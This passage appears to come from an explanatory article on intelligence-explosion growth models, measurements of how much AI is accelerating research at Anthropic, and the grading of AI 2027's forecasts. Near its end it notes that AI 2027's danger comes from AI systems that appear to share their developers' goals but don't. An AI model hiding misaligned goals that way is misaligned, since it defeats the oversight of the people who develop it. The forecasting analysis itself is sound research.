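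The roboticist Hans Moravec found that infinitely many generations of computers can fit into a finite time even if speeds don't double with each generation. If the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast as the first, the generations take 2, ½, 2/9, ⅛ … years, which add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only *n* times as fast, they take 2, 1, ⅔, ½ … years. Ten generations then take 5.9 years and a hundred take 10.4, and the total grows without limit.

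Ord turns this into a theorem. Growth through a series of loops is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many to add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner can complete infinitely many steps.
- The improvements, added together, have no upper limit.

A system can't make up for failing one condition by far exceeding the other. A loop that takes 1/*n* years on its *n*th trip never produces singular growth, even if each trip multiplies capability by an astronomical factor. But if the *n*th trip takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, growth is singular even when the improvements shrink as 1/*n*. So as long as the improvements don't shrink too quickly, their size matters little, and the outcome depends on how quickly the loop shortens.

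Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time could get arbitrarily close to zero. A better software framework around a model may take seconds to try out, a better main training run takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. An AI that could improve only the fast parts would soon run out of improvements. He thinks a plausible explosion would begin with today's exponential growth. Growth would speed up as machines replaced people in the improvement cycle, settle into a much faster exponential once the cycle could get no shorter, and then level off near some limit.

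He adds that this wouldn't make the process safe. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, the world would get a decade of progress every year, but the curve would have no unusual shape.

### Why the data cannot settle it

Growth can be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity, although on the standard equation it always ends in one. Suppose a capability score grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, the score follows e^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months. It is more than a thousand times its starting level after a year, and still finite at every later date.

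Finite data cannot show whether growth is singular unless one assumes a particular form of equation. Growth is singular if it would reach infinity in a finite time, but a company can observe only the growth that has already happened, and the rate may later rise or fall. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. He suggests also tracking how the exponent changes and how far the generation time can fall, and thinks governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times.

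This limits what forecasters can claim, but it should matter less to governments. A government preparing for the next two years needs to know roughly how fast AI will improve in that time. Both columns of Solomonoff's table give the same answer until the last three months before the supposed singularity.

### What survives a change of measure

All these equations contain *A*, and writers disagree about what it should measure. The statement "AI is improving faster than exponentially" can be true on one reasonable scale and false on another. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic, so if a program's odds against a fixed opponent rose faster than exponentially, its rating might rise only exponentially, or more slowly.

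A singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale. If a program's strength became infinite on 1 June, so would its rating, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Growth is therefore singular on all measures that go to infinity together or on none of them, however else they differ. The condition on generation times doesn't depend on the measure either, since it concerns hours and days. The estimates of *r*, however, can change with the measure. Ho and Whitfill, for example, think *r* might be lower if *A* measured intelligence, which may have grown more slowly than efficiency.

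One measure of an AI's progress can go to infinity while another stays finite. Suppose an AI does a series of one-hour tasks, and we track its mean time between failures, as engineers often do for machines. If it gets 90% of the tasks right, it fails about once every 10 hours. At 99% it fails about once every 100 hours, at 99.9% about once every 1,000, and at 100% never, which makes the time between failures infinite. A chart of that time would show a singularity when the AI stopped making mistakes, while a chart of accuracy would rise gently to 100% and stop. Ord compares this with the edge of a black hole, where a quantity in the original equations became infinite only because of the coordinates physicists had chosen.

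Ord thinks that time horizons, which measure the length of task an AI can complete, behave somewhat like the time between failures. An AI with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task in the test perfectly, at any length. It might still be bad at learning on the job or having new ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing. Ord also doubts that growth in time horizons would make the loop much shorter, because a time horizon is a duration rather than a speed. Rapidly growing time horizons are useful to anyone who wants to delegate long tasks, but they aren't enough to show that an intelligence explosion has begun.

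Efficiency, the measure in most of the models, has a similar weakness. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Even with unlimited computing, an AI might stop improving at tasks that nobody knows how to mark. Ord says a model with *A* as efficiency describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, since greater efficiency produces more researchers but not cleverer ones. Ho and Whitfill say infinite copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would arguably have had little effect on the world.

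### What the models add to Good and Bostrom

Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues object that it might not follow if ideas get harder to find or if something else slows the feedback loop. The condition that λ exceeds β supplies the step missing from Good's argument. This condition could be false, and on some of the estimates it is.

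The models improve on Bostrom's equation in a similar way. Bostrom's equation alone does not restrict how recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of improvement, changes. In Jones's equation, if λ is 1, recalcitrance equals *A*^(β−1)/δ, so each constant value of β allows only one pattern, which data can show to be wrong.

Sumpter complained in 2013 that he could think of many models of an explosion, with many parameters that nobody could estimate. People have now estimated some of them, though too loosely to tell whether *r* is above or below 1. The choice between models is still open, as he said, but it is much easier to see. Ord could show that the singularity in the standard equation depends on using a power of *A* because the earlier models include that power explicitly. Nobody could have examined Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow in the same way,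 because he gave no equation for it.

The models have also been useful in safety planning. Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from AGI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), uses the condition that λ/β exceeds 1. It treats the evidence as inconclusive but the possibility as plausible enough to prepare for.

Better estimates will need new data. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers, to test directly whether chips are the bottleneck. A reader of their article preferred to study the tasks AI would have to take over and what stops it from doing them. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

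## Recursive self-improvement and the measured speed-up of AI research

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much their models help build the next ones. They call this recursive self-improvement, a phrase whose meaning has changed since Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about it in 2008.

Yudkowsky used "recursive self-improvement" to mean a program that redesigns the algorithms it thinks with, runs the better version at once, and uses that version to find the next improvement. Today people mostly use the phrase for a process at companies such as Anthropic. Engineers there use the company's Claude models to write code and help with experiments, the company spends months training a new model, and the engineers then use the new model for the same work.

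When a company uses its AI model to help build a better one, it is hard to say what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is. The old model does not improve, because its successor is a separate system, so it is more natural to say that the company improves itself. Computer makers were doing that long before AI, whenever they used their machines to design better ones. Whether the model or the company is the "self" matters for forecasts, because a company has to hire people, buy chips and wait for training runs to finish.

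Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses a stricter standard, which is AI research with no human involved. In *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), he gives a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor unaided. People may argue about what counts as "could plausibly", but the forecast could still turn out to be wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also places recursive self-improvement in the future, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he accepts that AI is already making research much faster. On the broad definition, that means recursive self-improvement has begun. Asking how much faster the research is going is more useful than asking whether to call it recursive self-improvement.

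### Counting code

Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its products and systems, according to company figures reported by Tom's Hardware. This share is weak evidence of how much Claude speeds up the work. Claude could write 100% of the code without engineers finishing their projects any sooner, while a share of only 80% could accompany a fivefold rise in code output if engineers wrote as much as before and Claude added four times that amount.

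Code output per person is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged eight times as much code per contributor per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

How large could the true gain be? Thomas Kwa works at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. In a note whose conclusions some of his colleagues reject, Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else, such as thinking and interpreting results. He combines the two with a standard economic formula:

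research output = (code)^½ × (other work)^½

If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work doesn't change, output rises only by a factor of √8, or about 2.83, because the researcher can test many more ideas but has no more good ones.

Kwa found that the answer changes little if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work, because researchers would move their time to wherever it was most useful. Even instant coding would free only half of the working day, letting researchers do twice as much other work. If every piece of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, they would then need only twice as much code. The eightfold rise therefore means that either the proportions aren't fixed or people are producing a lot of code they don't need.

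Faster researchers are also limited by the supply of chips. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of research rises with the researchers' speed to the power 0.55 if computing power stays the same. By this formula, making each researcher 2.83 times as fast makes the research as a whole 1.77 times as fast.

In these figures, a line written by AI counts the same as a line written by a person. In an earlier METR trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that half of it might have very little value. The table applies these discounts to Kwa's simplest formula.

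| Assumption about the new code | Rise in comparable code | Speed-up of each researcher | Speed-up of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the old, line for line | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.83 times as long for the same task | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 times as long, and half of it nearly worthless | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5 for each researcher. He assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, which they may not do if AI has made coding the most enjoyable part of the job. But his calculation also leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding.

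### Asking people, and testing them

Another approach is to ask the people who use AI. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. METR expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure. Someone who uses AI to make ten charts in an hour when they needed only two has gained a lot of speed but much less value.

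Anthropic staff give higher estimates, putting their productivity gain from a model called Mythos Preview at about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one straightforward reading of that figure, which is that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead work four hours for every hour that passed, without tiring. Greenblatt thinks it very unlikely that the models are that useful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the average answer in informal staff polls had reached twelvefold by October 2026. The staff voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

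METR was just as critical of a survey that supported the opposite conclusion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used the survey to argue that its models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that the survey provided little evidence for that conclusion. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

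Controlled trials should measure the speed-up more reliably than opinions do. In a trial METR ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer when they used AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial still shows how unreliable self-reports can be, but it is poor evidence about the tools of late 2026.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with a larger trial that METR began in August 2025. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of their tasks without AI, a problem that gets worse as AI becomes more useful. If the developers who refused are the ones who gain most from AI, the trial will underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up, and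 it could not reliably time people who had several AI agents working at once.

### Time horizons

Researchers can also test the models directly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts. Length is how long the task takes a skilled person, not the AI.

METR first times people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has the AI attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

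probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its horizon is four hours and *b* is 1. Its horizon at 80% reliability is one hour.

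AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. A test task has to make sense to a newcomer and have an answer that somebody can score. An engineer's work also depends on knowledge of the project and the people involved, so the figure doesn't mean that the model can replace an engineer for a morning.

The method works well while the test includes plenty of tasks that the AI fails. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. The formula shows why a time horizon becomes uncertain. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take people 16 hours, and a new model completes 85% of them. Its horizon is about 91 hours if *b* is 1 and about 514 hours if *b*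 is 0.5. To find out which is right, testers would need tasks that take a skilled person weeks or months, and would have to pay people to do them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An index that combines many benchmarks does not rely on any single test. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI, which includes the company's unreleased models. If AI is speeding up research, AECI scores should start to climb faster.

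METR looked for this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, but did not try out the unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

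Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

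As with the models that completed 60%, 80% and 90% of their tasks, the answer depends on the choice of scale, so the benchmark scores alone are compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling. METR had other evidence, and most of its team concluded that "about twice as fast" was likely, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

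METR is confident that computing power for training did not start to grow faster, so something else must explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase and other changes for the rest. If so, AI alone has raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR calls this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's researchers disagree about the cause. One said that people used to skip experiments that would have taken a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

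Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and used it to redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who saw it might still disagree. The arrangement at least let METR say where the redactions affected its conclusions. METR also disclosed that one team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and that METR might lose access in future if it criticised the redactions.

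### Other explanations for the same curve

The best rival explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread by a pseudonymous blogger. In 2024 OpenAI began releasing reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's scores on the public version of the index then began to rise about twice as fast. Nobody credited AI assistance, because the coding agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's scores did not begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025, so perhaps it simply got the benefit of the new training method a year late.

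Data from Epoch AI support part of this. On three of its four measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as before, though other curves also fitted the data well. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

If AI assistance is the main cause, the rise in OpenAI's scores should speed up a second time, since its researchers use similar agents. If Anthropic was instead only catching up, its pace should stay the same or fall back. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later.

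Others suspect that progress made a single jump. Anthropic's Mythos models score far above earlier models, and someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old pace. The scores of unreleased models kept climbing steeply, which counts against this. But in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted quite well. A jump won't repeat every year, so someone who mistakes part of it for a trend will expect too much progress in 2027.

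### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A twofold speed-up matters to Anthropic for another reason. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in the July 2026 version:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
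- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026), meaning that the models scored so well that the tests no longer registered improvement.

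METR also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

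By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had already met it.

Anthropic's public statement was true if the real figure was 1.97, but a reader of the private version would have learned something quite different. The difference is visible only because the policy contains a number. If the threshold had been only "dramatically accelerated progress", Anthropic could have said that its progress was not yet dramatic, and METR would have had nothing to calculate.

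The estimate narrowed the argument without settling it. One open question is the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, the estimate falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR also warns that Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025. Another question is how sure anyone has to be that progress has doubled. Arguing over whether the figure is 1.97 or 2.03 makes little sense when the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A better threshold would specify a probability, for example by applying as soon as Anthropic thinks there is a 30% chance that progress has doubled.

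Cotra has the better argument on the second condition, because it only requires that AI is "plausibly" the cause, and METR thinks AI is probably the main cause. On the first condition, the published evidence makes a doubling about as likely as not. Because the threshold is meant as an early warning, that seems enough reason to act as if it has been crossed.

### From a doubling to an explosion

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra divides progress into two sources, better software and more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better software takes both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers alone would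 have to work nine times as fast to triple the pace of software improvement, or four times as fast to double it. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she thinks the required speed-up of researchers today may be around tenfold.

Cotra notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain in the staff polls. But it is far above the 2.5 that Kwa estimated from code output in the second quarter. AI may have become much more useful since then, or it may help a lot with work other than coding, which Kwa left out. Otherwise, METR has given AI too much credit. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing code output and time spent on other work for the same months as the index scores.

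A doubling is different from an explosion, which on a fixed stock of chips requires each software gain to bring about the next one sooner (λ > β). Anthropic's computing power kept growing at roughly the old rate, so its stock of chips was not fixed. Twelve months of scores also do not show what type of growth was under way.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who estimated some of the growth models' parameters, divides the loop into three questions: how much extra research labour a better model provides, how much that labour achieves without extra chips, and how much better the next model becomes as a result. He now thinks better models provide much more labour than he had believed, because about two years of progress on the index seems to have produced a great deal of it. He has changed his mind only slightly about how much labour can achieve without extra chips. METR's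 result counts against the extreme view that extra labour achieves almost nothing unless computing power grows faster too. It doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Davidson concludes that the evidence makes an explosion moderately more likely and that "it could still go either way", which seems about right. Cotra's headline claim, that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, depends on the speed-up compounding, and nobody has yet measured a second doubling.

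By her own argument, if new ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice the old rate. If the pace stayed at twice the old rate through 2027, that would therefore mean AI was still becoming more useful, but not quickly enough for an explosion. Supporters of an explosion should expect three or four times the old rate, even if computing power and staff grow no faster than before. Both sides could write down their probabilities for these outcomes now, if they also agree on the index and the scale.

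## AI 2027 and the grading of its forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, forecast how much AI would be speeding up AI research by now. It tells a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, which automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. The story has two endings, one in which OpenBrain slows down and one in which it races on, but the authors say they aimed for predictive accuracy. They included many figures that could turn out wrong, and they have since graded them in public.

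AI 2027 took its title from the year it rated most likely for superintelligence, but its median dates were somewhat later. These are compatible because a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other single year, and still think superintelligence will probably come after 2029. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, that will count against the forecast, but less than the title suggests.

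### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The first milestone in the story is a superhuman coder, an AI that does all the programming at an AI company as well as the best engineers, but faster, and is cheap enough to run in large numbers. OpenBrain has one in March 2027. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which can also do the rest of the research, including deciding which experiments to run. Superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

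The milestones come so close together because AI speeds up research, which AI 2027 measures only by progress in algorithms. In early 2026 OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI. By the end of 2026 it improves them twice as fast as it would without AI, and in January 2027 a new model raises this to three times as fast.

AI 2027's takeoff model estimates how long people without AI would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divides that time by how much AI speeds up research. A step that would take people a hundred years takes five months if research runs 240 times as fast. Anyone who finds five months absurd has to dispute either the hundred-year estimate or the 240-fold speed-up.

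A separate timeline model uses two methods to predict when the superhuman coder will arrive. One extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons until they are long enough for a superhuman coder. The other estimates when AI will master a set of research-engineering tasks, then adds time for each gap between those tasks and the real job.

### titotal's critique

METR had found that time horizons were doubling every several months. AI 2027 gave a 45% chance that the doublings would speed up, and modelled this by making each one 10% shorter than the last. One argument for such a curve is that somebody who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so later doublings should require fewer new skills. That is plausible, but it doesn't justify 10% over other rates.

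The shape of the curve has a large effect. Suppose the first doubling takes five months, and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 2,048 hours, about a year of full-time work. The table shows how long it takes to reach that horizon from two starting points.

| Horizon at the start | If every doubling takes 5 months | If each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 55 months | 34 months |
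| 56 seconds | 85 months | 42 months |

An AI with a horizon 64 times shorter reaches the target two and a half years later on the first curve, but only about seven months later on the second. On the second curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the horizon becomes infinite after 5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 50 months, whatever its starting length. A forecast made with the second curve therefore depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape and fairly little on what AI can do at the start.

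The pseudonymous writer titotal made this curve a main target of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025, and found no good justification for it. titotal also asked whether the authors had been circulating a false graph. They had shared a chart of future time horizons with a steeper curve than a central run of their own model, and later acknowledged the error.

Eli Lifland, who built much of the timeline model, checked titotal's critique for factual errors before publication. He and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, but they still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland thought someone who ruled out the accelerating curve but accepted the rest of the model should consider that outcome much less likely, but still give it more than a 10% chance.

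The authors had also published their code, so others could test the assumption. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, reports that its writer had already run the simulation with the probability of the accelerating curve set to about zero, because the curve looked suspicious.

titotal was right about the curve, and the authors' reply concedes much of the point. A badly supported model can still give a roughly correct date, but then the model deserves little of the credit. In December 2025 the authors replaced it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. A significant part of the delay came from expecting smaller research speed-ups before that point.

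### Sixty-five per cent of the pace

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the story's first nine months with what happened. It estimates a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means reality is keeping up with the story and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. For example, the story had the leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the story came out in April and $500 billion in October. The rise took about six months instead of the predicted two, a pace of roughly a third.

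Overall they put the pace at about 65%. The table gives some of the individual results.

| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Company valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth in METR's 80% time horizon | A central run of the model | 1.04 times the forecast pace |
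| The same growth | The mistaken graph | 0.66 times the forecast pace |
| Research speed-up from AI | A rise during 2025 | Behind |
| Growth in computing power | Continued rapid growth | Mostly on pace |

The best system's coding score rose only 2.5 percentage points, far short of the 13 that AI 2027 expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that survey respondents also expected too much, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. Because nearly everybody overestimated the coding score, it does little to distinguish the scenario from rival forecasts. Revenue distinguishes them better, because the same respondents underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

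Time horizons were slightly ahead of the model and a third behind the graph that titotal questioned, so the authors could grade their forecast a hit using the model or a miss using the graph. They reported both results. Readers who had seen only the graph in 2025 would reasonably call the forecast a miss.

Even AI 2027's accurate forecast of task lengths depends on METR's tasks, which have clear answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the forecast with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the forecast task lengths were more than 110 times those either company found in its own work. OpenAI's internal figure also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 implies. Some of those real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and Anthropic's models may be further ahead, as Naam's critics have suggested. Still,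 a forecast about automating research should hold for real research tasks, and so far this one has matched the benchmark much better than it has matched those tasks.

Research speed-up got a low mark because the estimate it was measured from was later lowered. AI 2027 was written before METR published its trial in which AI slowed developers down. After seeing the trial, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its new estimate for late 2025 came out close to the old one for the start of the story. Suppose somebody forecasts a rise from 1.1 to 1.3, and later learns that the true figures were 1.0 and 1.1. The rise was half as large as predicted, but it looks like zero when measured from the original 1.1. The AI Futures Project says this "arguably" makes the grade unfairly harsh. The grade does understate the growth, though the level was also lower than forecast.

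### Who chose the average

Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, where the forecasts had done well. The mean pace across all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped the predictions by subject, so that computing power counted only once, and got 58–66%. They argued, reasonably, that it is harder to predict how capable an AI will be for a given amount of computing than how much computing there will be.

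In July 2026 they added a note that, with more data, the pace looked more like 75%. The next month *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70–90%. By then they had dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had gone badly, and the late-2025 computing forecasts, which had mostly gone well. They had also begun to grade speed-ups inside companies separately from those available to the public. Some of the rise from 65% may therefore come from these changes in what was graded. A fixed list of predictions, with the weights published in 2025, would have prevented this doubt.

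Forecasters who grade themselves are tempted to be generous, as Kurzweil's 86% shows. Lifland and Kokotajlo seem to have resisted this fairly well. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review written in autumn 2025, graded their forecasts more generously than they did and found progress only about a month behind the story.

They also said which descriptive predictions were easy. AI 2027 predicted that an AI company would have a written specification of how its models should behave, which was already true at publication. A better prediction was that coding agents would begin to change programming while personal assistants struggled to catch on. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but in February they put the lead at two months at most. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but found no sign that it had.

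The part of *AI 2027* that most worries its authors has hardly been tested. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade "the model was aligned" the way they grade a benchmark score. The danger in the story comes from AI systems that appear to share their developers' goals but don't, and an accurate revenue forecast doesn't show whether such systems will exist.

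The authors use the measured pace to re-date the rest of the story, which assumes that reality is following the same path more slowly. At 65% of the story's pace, the takeoff it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 once they allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. But in the first year, a world heading for an intelligence explosion at 65% of the pace looks much like one in which progress never accelerates. The research speed-up would distinguish the two, and in February it was among the weakest results.

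### The scenario's two and METR's two

By November the position had reversed. In AI 2027, AI doubles the pace of research at the end of 2026, and METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, so the match is less exact than it looks.

OpenBrain's speed-up covers algorithms but not growth in computing power, while METR's covers all progress in the models. According to a fan wiki's page on *AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, like Cotra, attributes about half of recent progress to algorithms. On that estimate, OpenBrain's twofold speed-up makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. METR's figure also includes causes other than AI, and removing them leaves a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

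| | The story, end of 2026 | Anthropic, from METR's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in algorithms, due to AI | 2 | About 2.4 |
| All progress, due to AI | About 1.5 | About 1.7 |
| All progress, from every cause | – | About 1.9 |

On this rough conversion, reality is a month or two ahead of the story, since OpenBrain's speed-up reaches three in January. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the lead at five months. A difference in baselines could widen the gap. The story compares OpenBrain's pace with what it would be at that moment without AI, whereas METR compares Anthropic's pace with its own past pace. If ideas have become harder to find since 2024, Anthropic needs more help from AI to reach a given multiple of its old pace.

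METR's uncertainty matters more than the choice of conversion. Its team would not have been surprised by an overall factor of 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, the speed-up in algorithms would be about 1.5. OpenBrain reached that level in early 2026, so the story would be most of a year ahead of reality.

Even so, the result astonished the people who wrote the story. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their newer model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most other forecasters had also underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

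When a result has a probability of 4% on a well-tested model, it is sensible to ask whether the measurement is wrong. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, gives two reasons to think AI's share is smaller than METR guessed:

- METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more of it, because more productive researchers can make better use of it. If it grew at twice its usual rate, that alone would raise overall progress by a factor of 1.24.
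- OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep its best current models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

The first is a serious gap in the evidence, and Anthropic could close it by publishing one growth rate. The second is weaker than it looks. GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant, so the answers leave out whatever help it gave. The answers also come from a different company.

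### Did the revisions predict anything?

The authors have moved their dates both earlier and later. The milestones in the table differ slightly. "Full automation of coding" means a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code, which is a slightly lower bar than the original superhuman coder milestone.

| Date of forecast | What the authors expected |
|---|---|
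| April 2025 | Superhuman coder in March 2027 in the story; Lifland's own median was 2030 |
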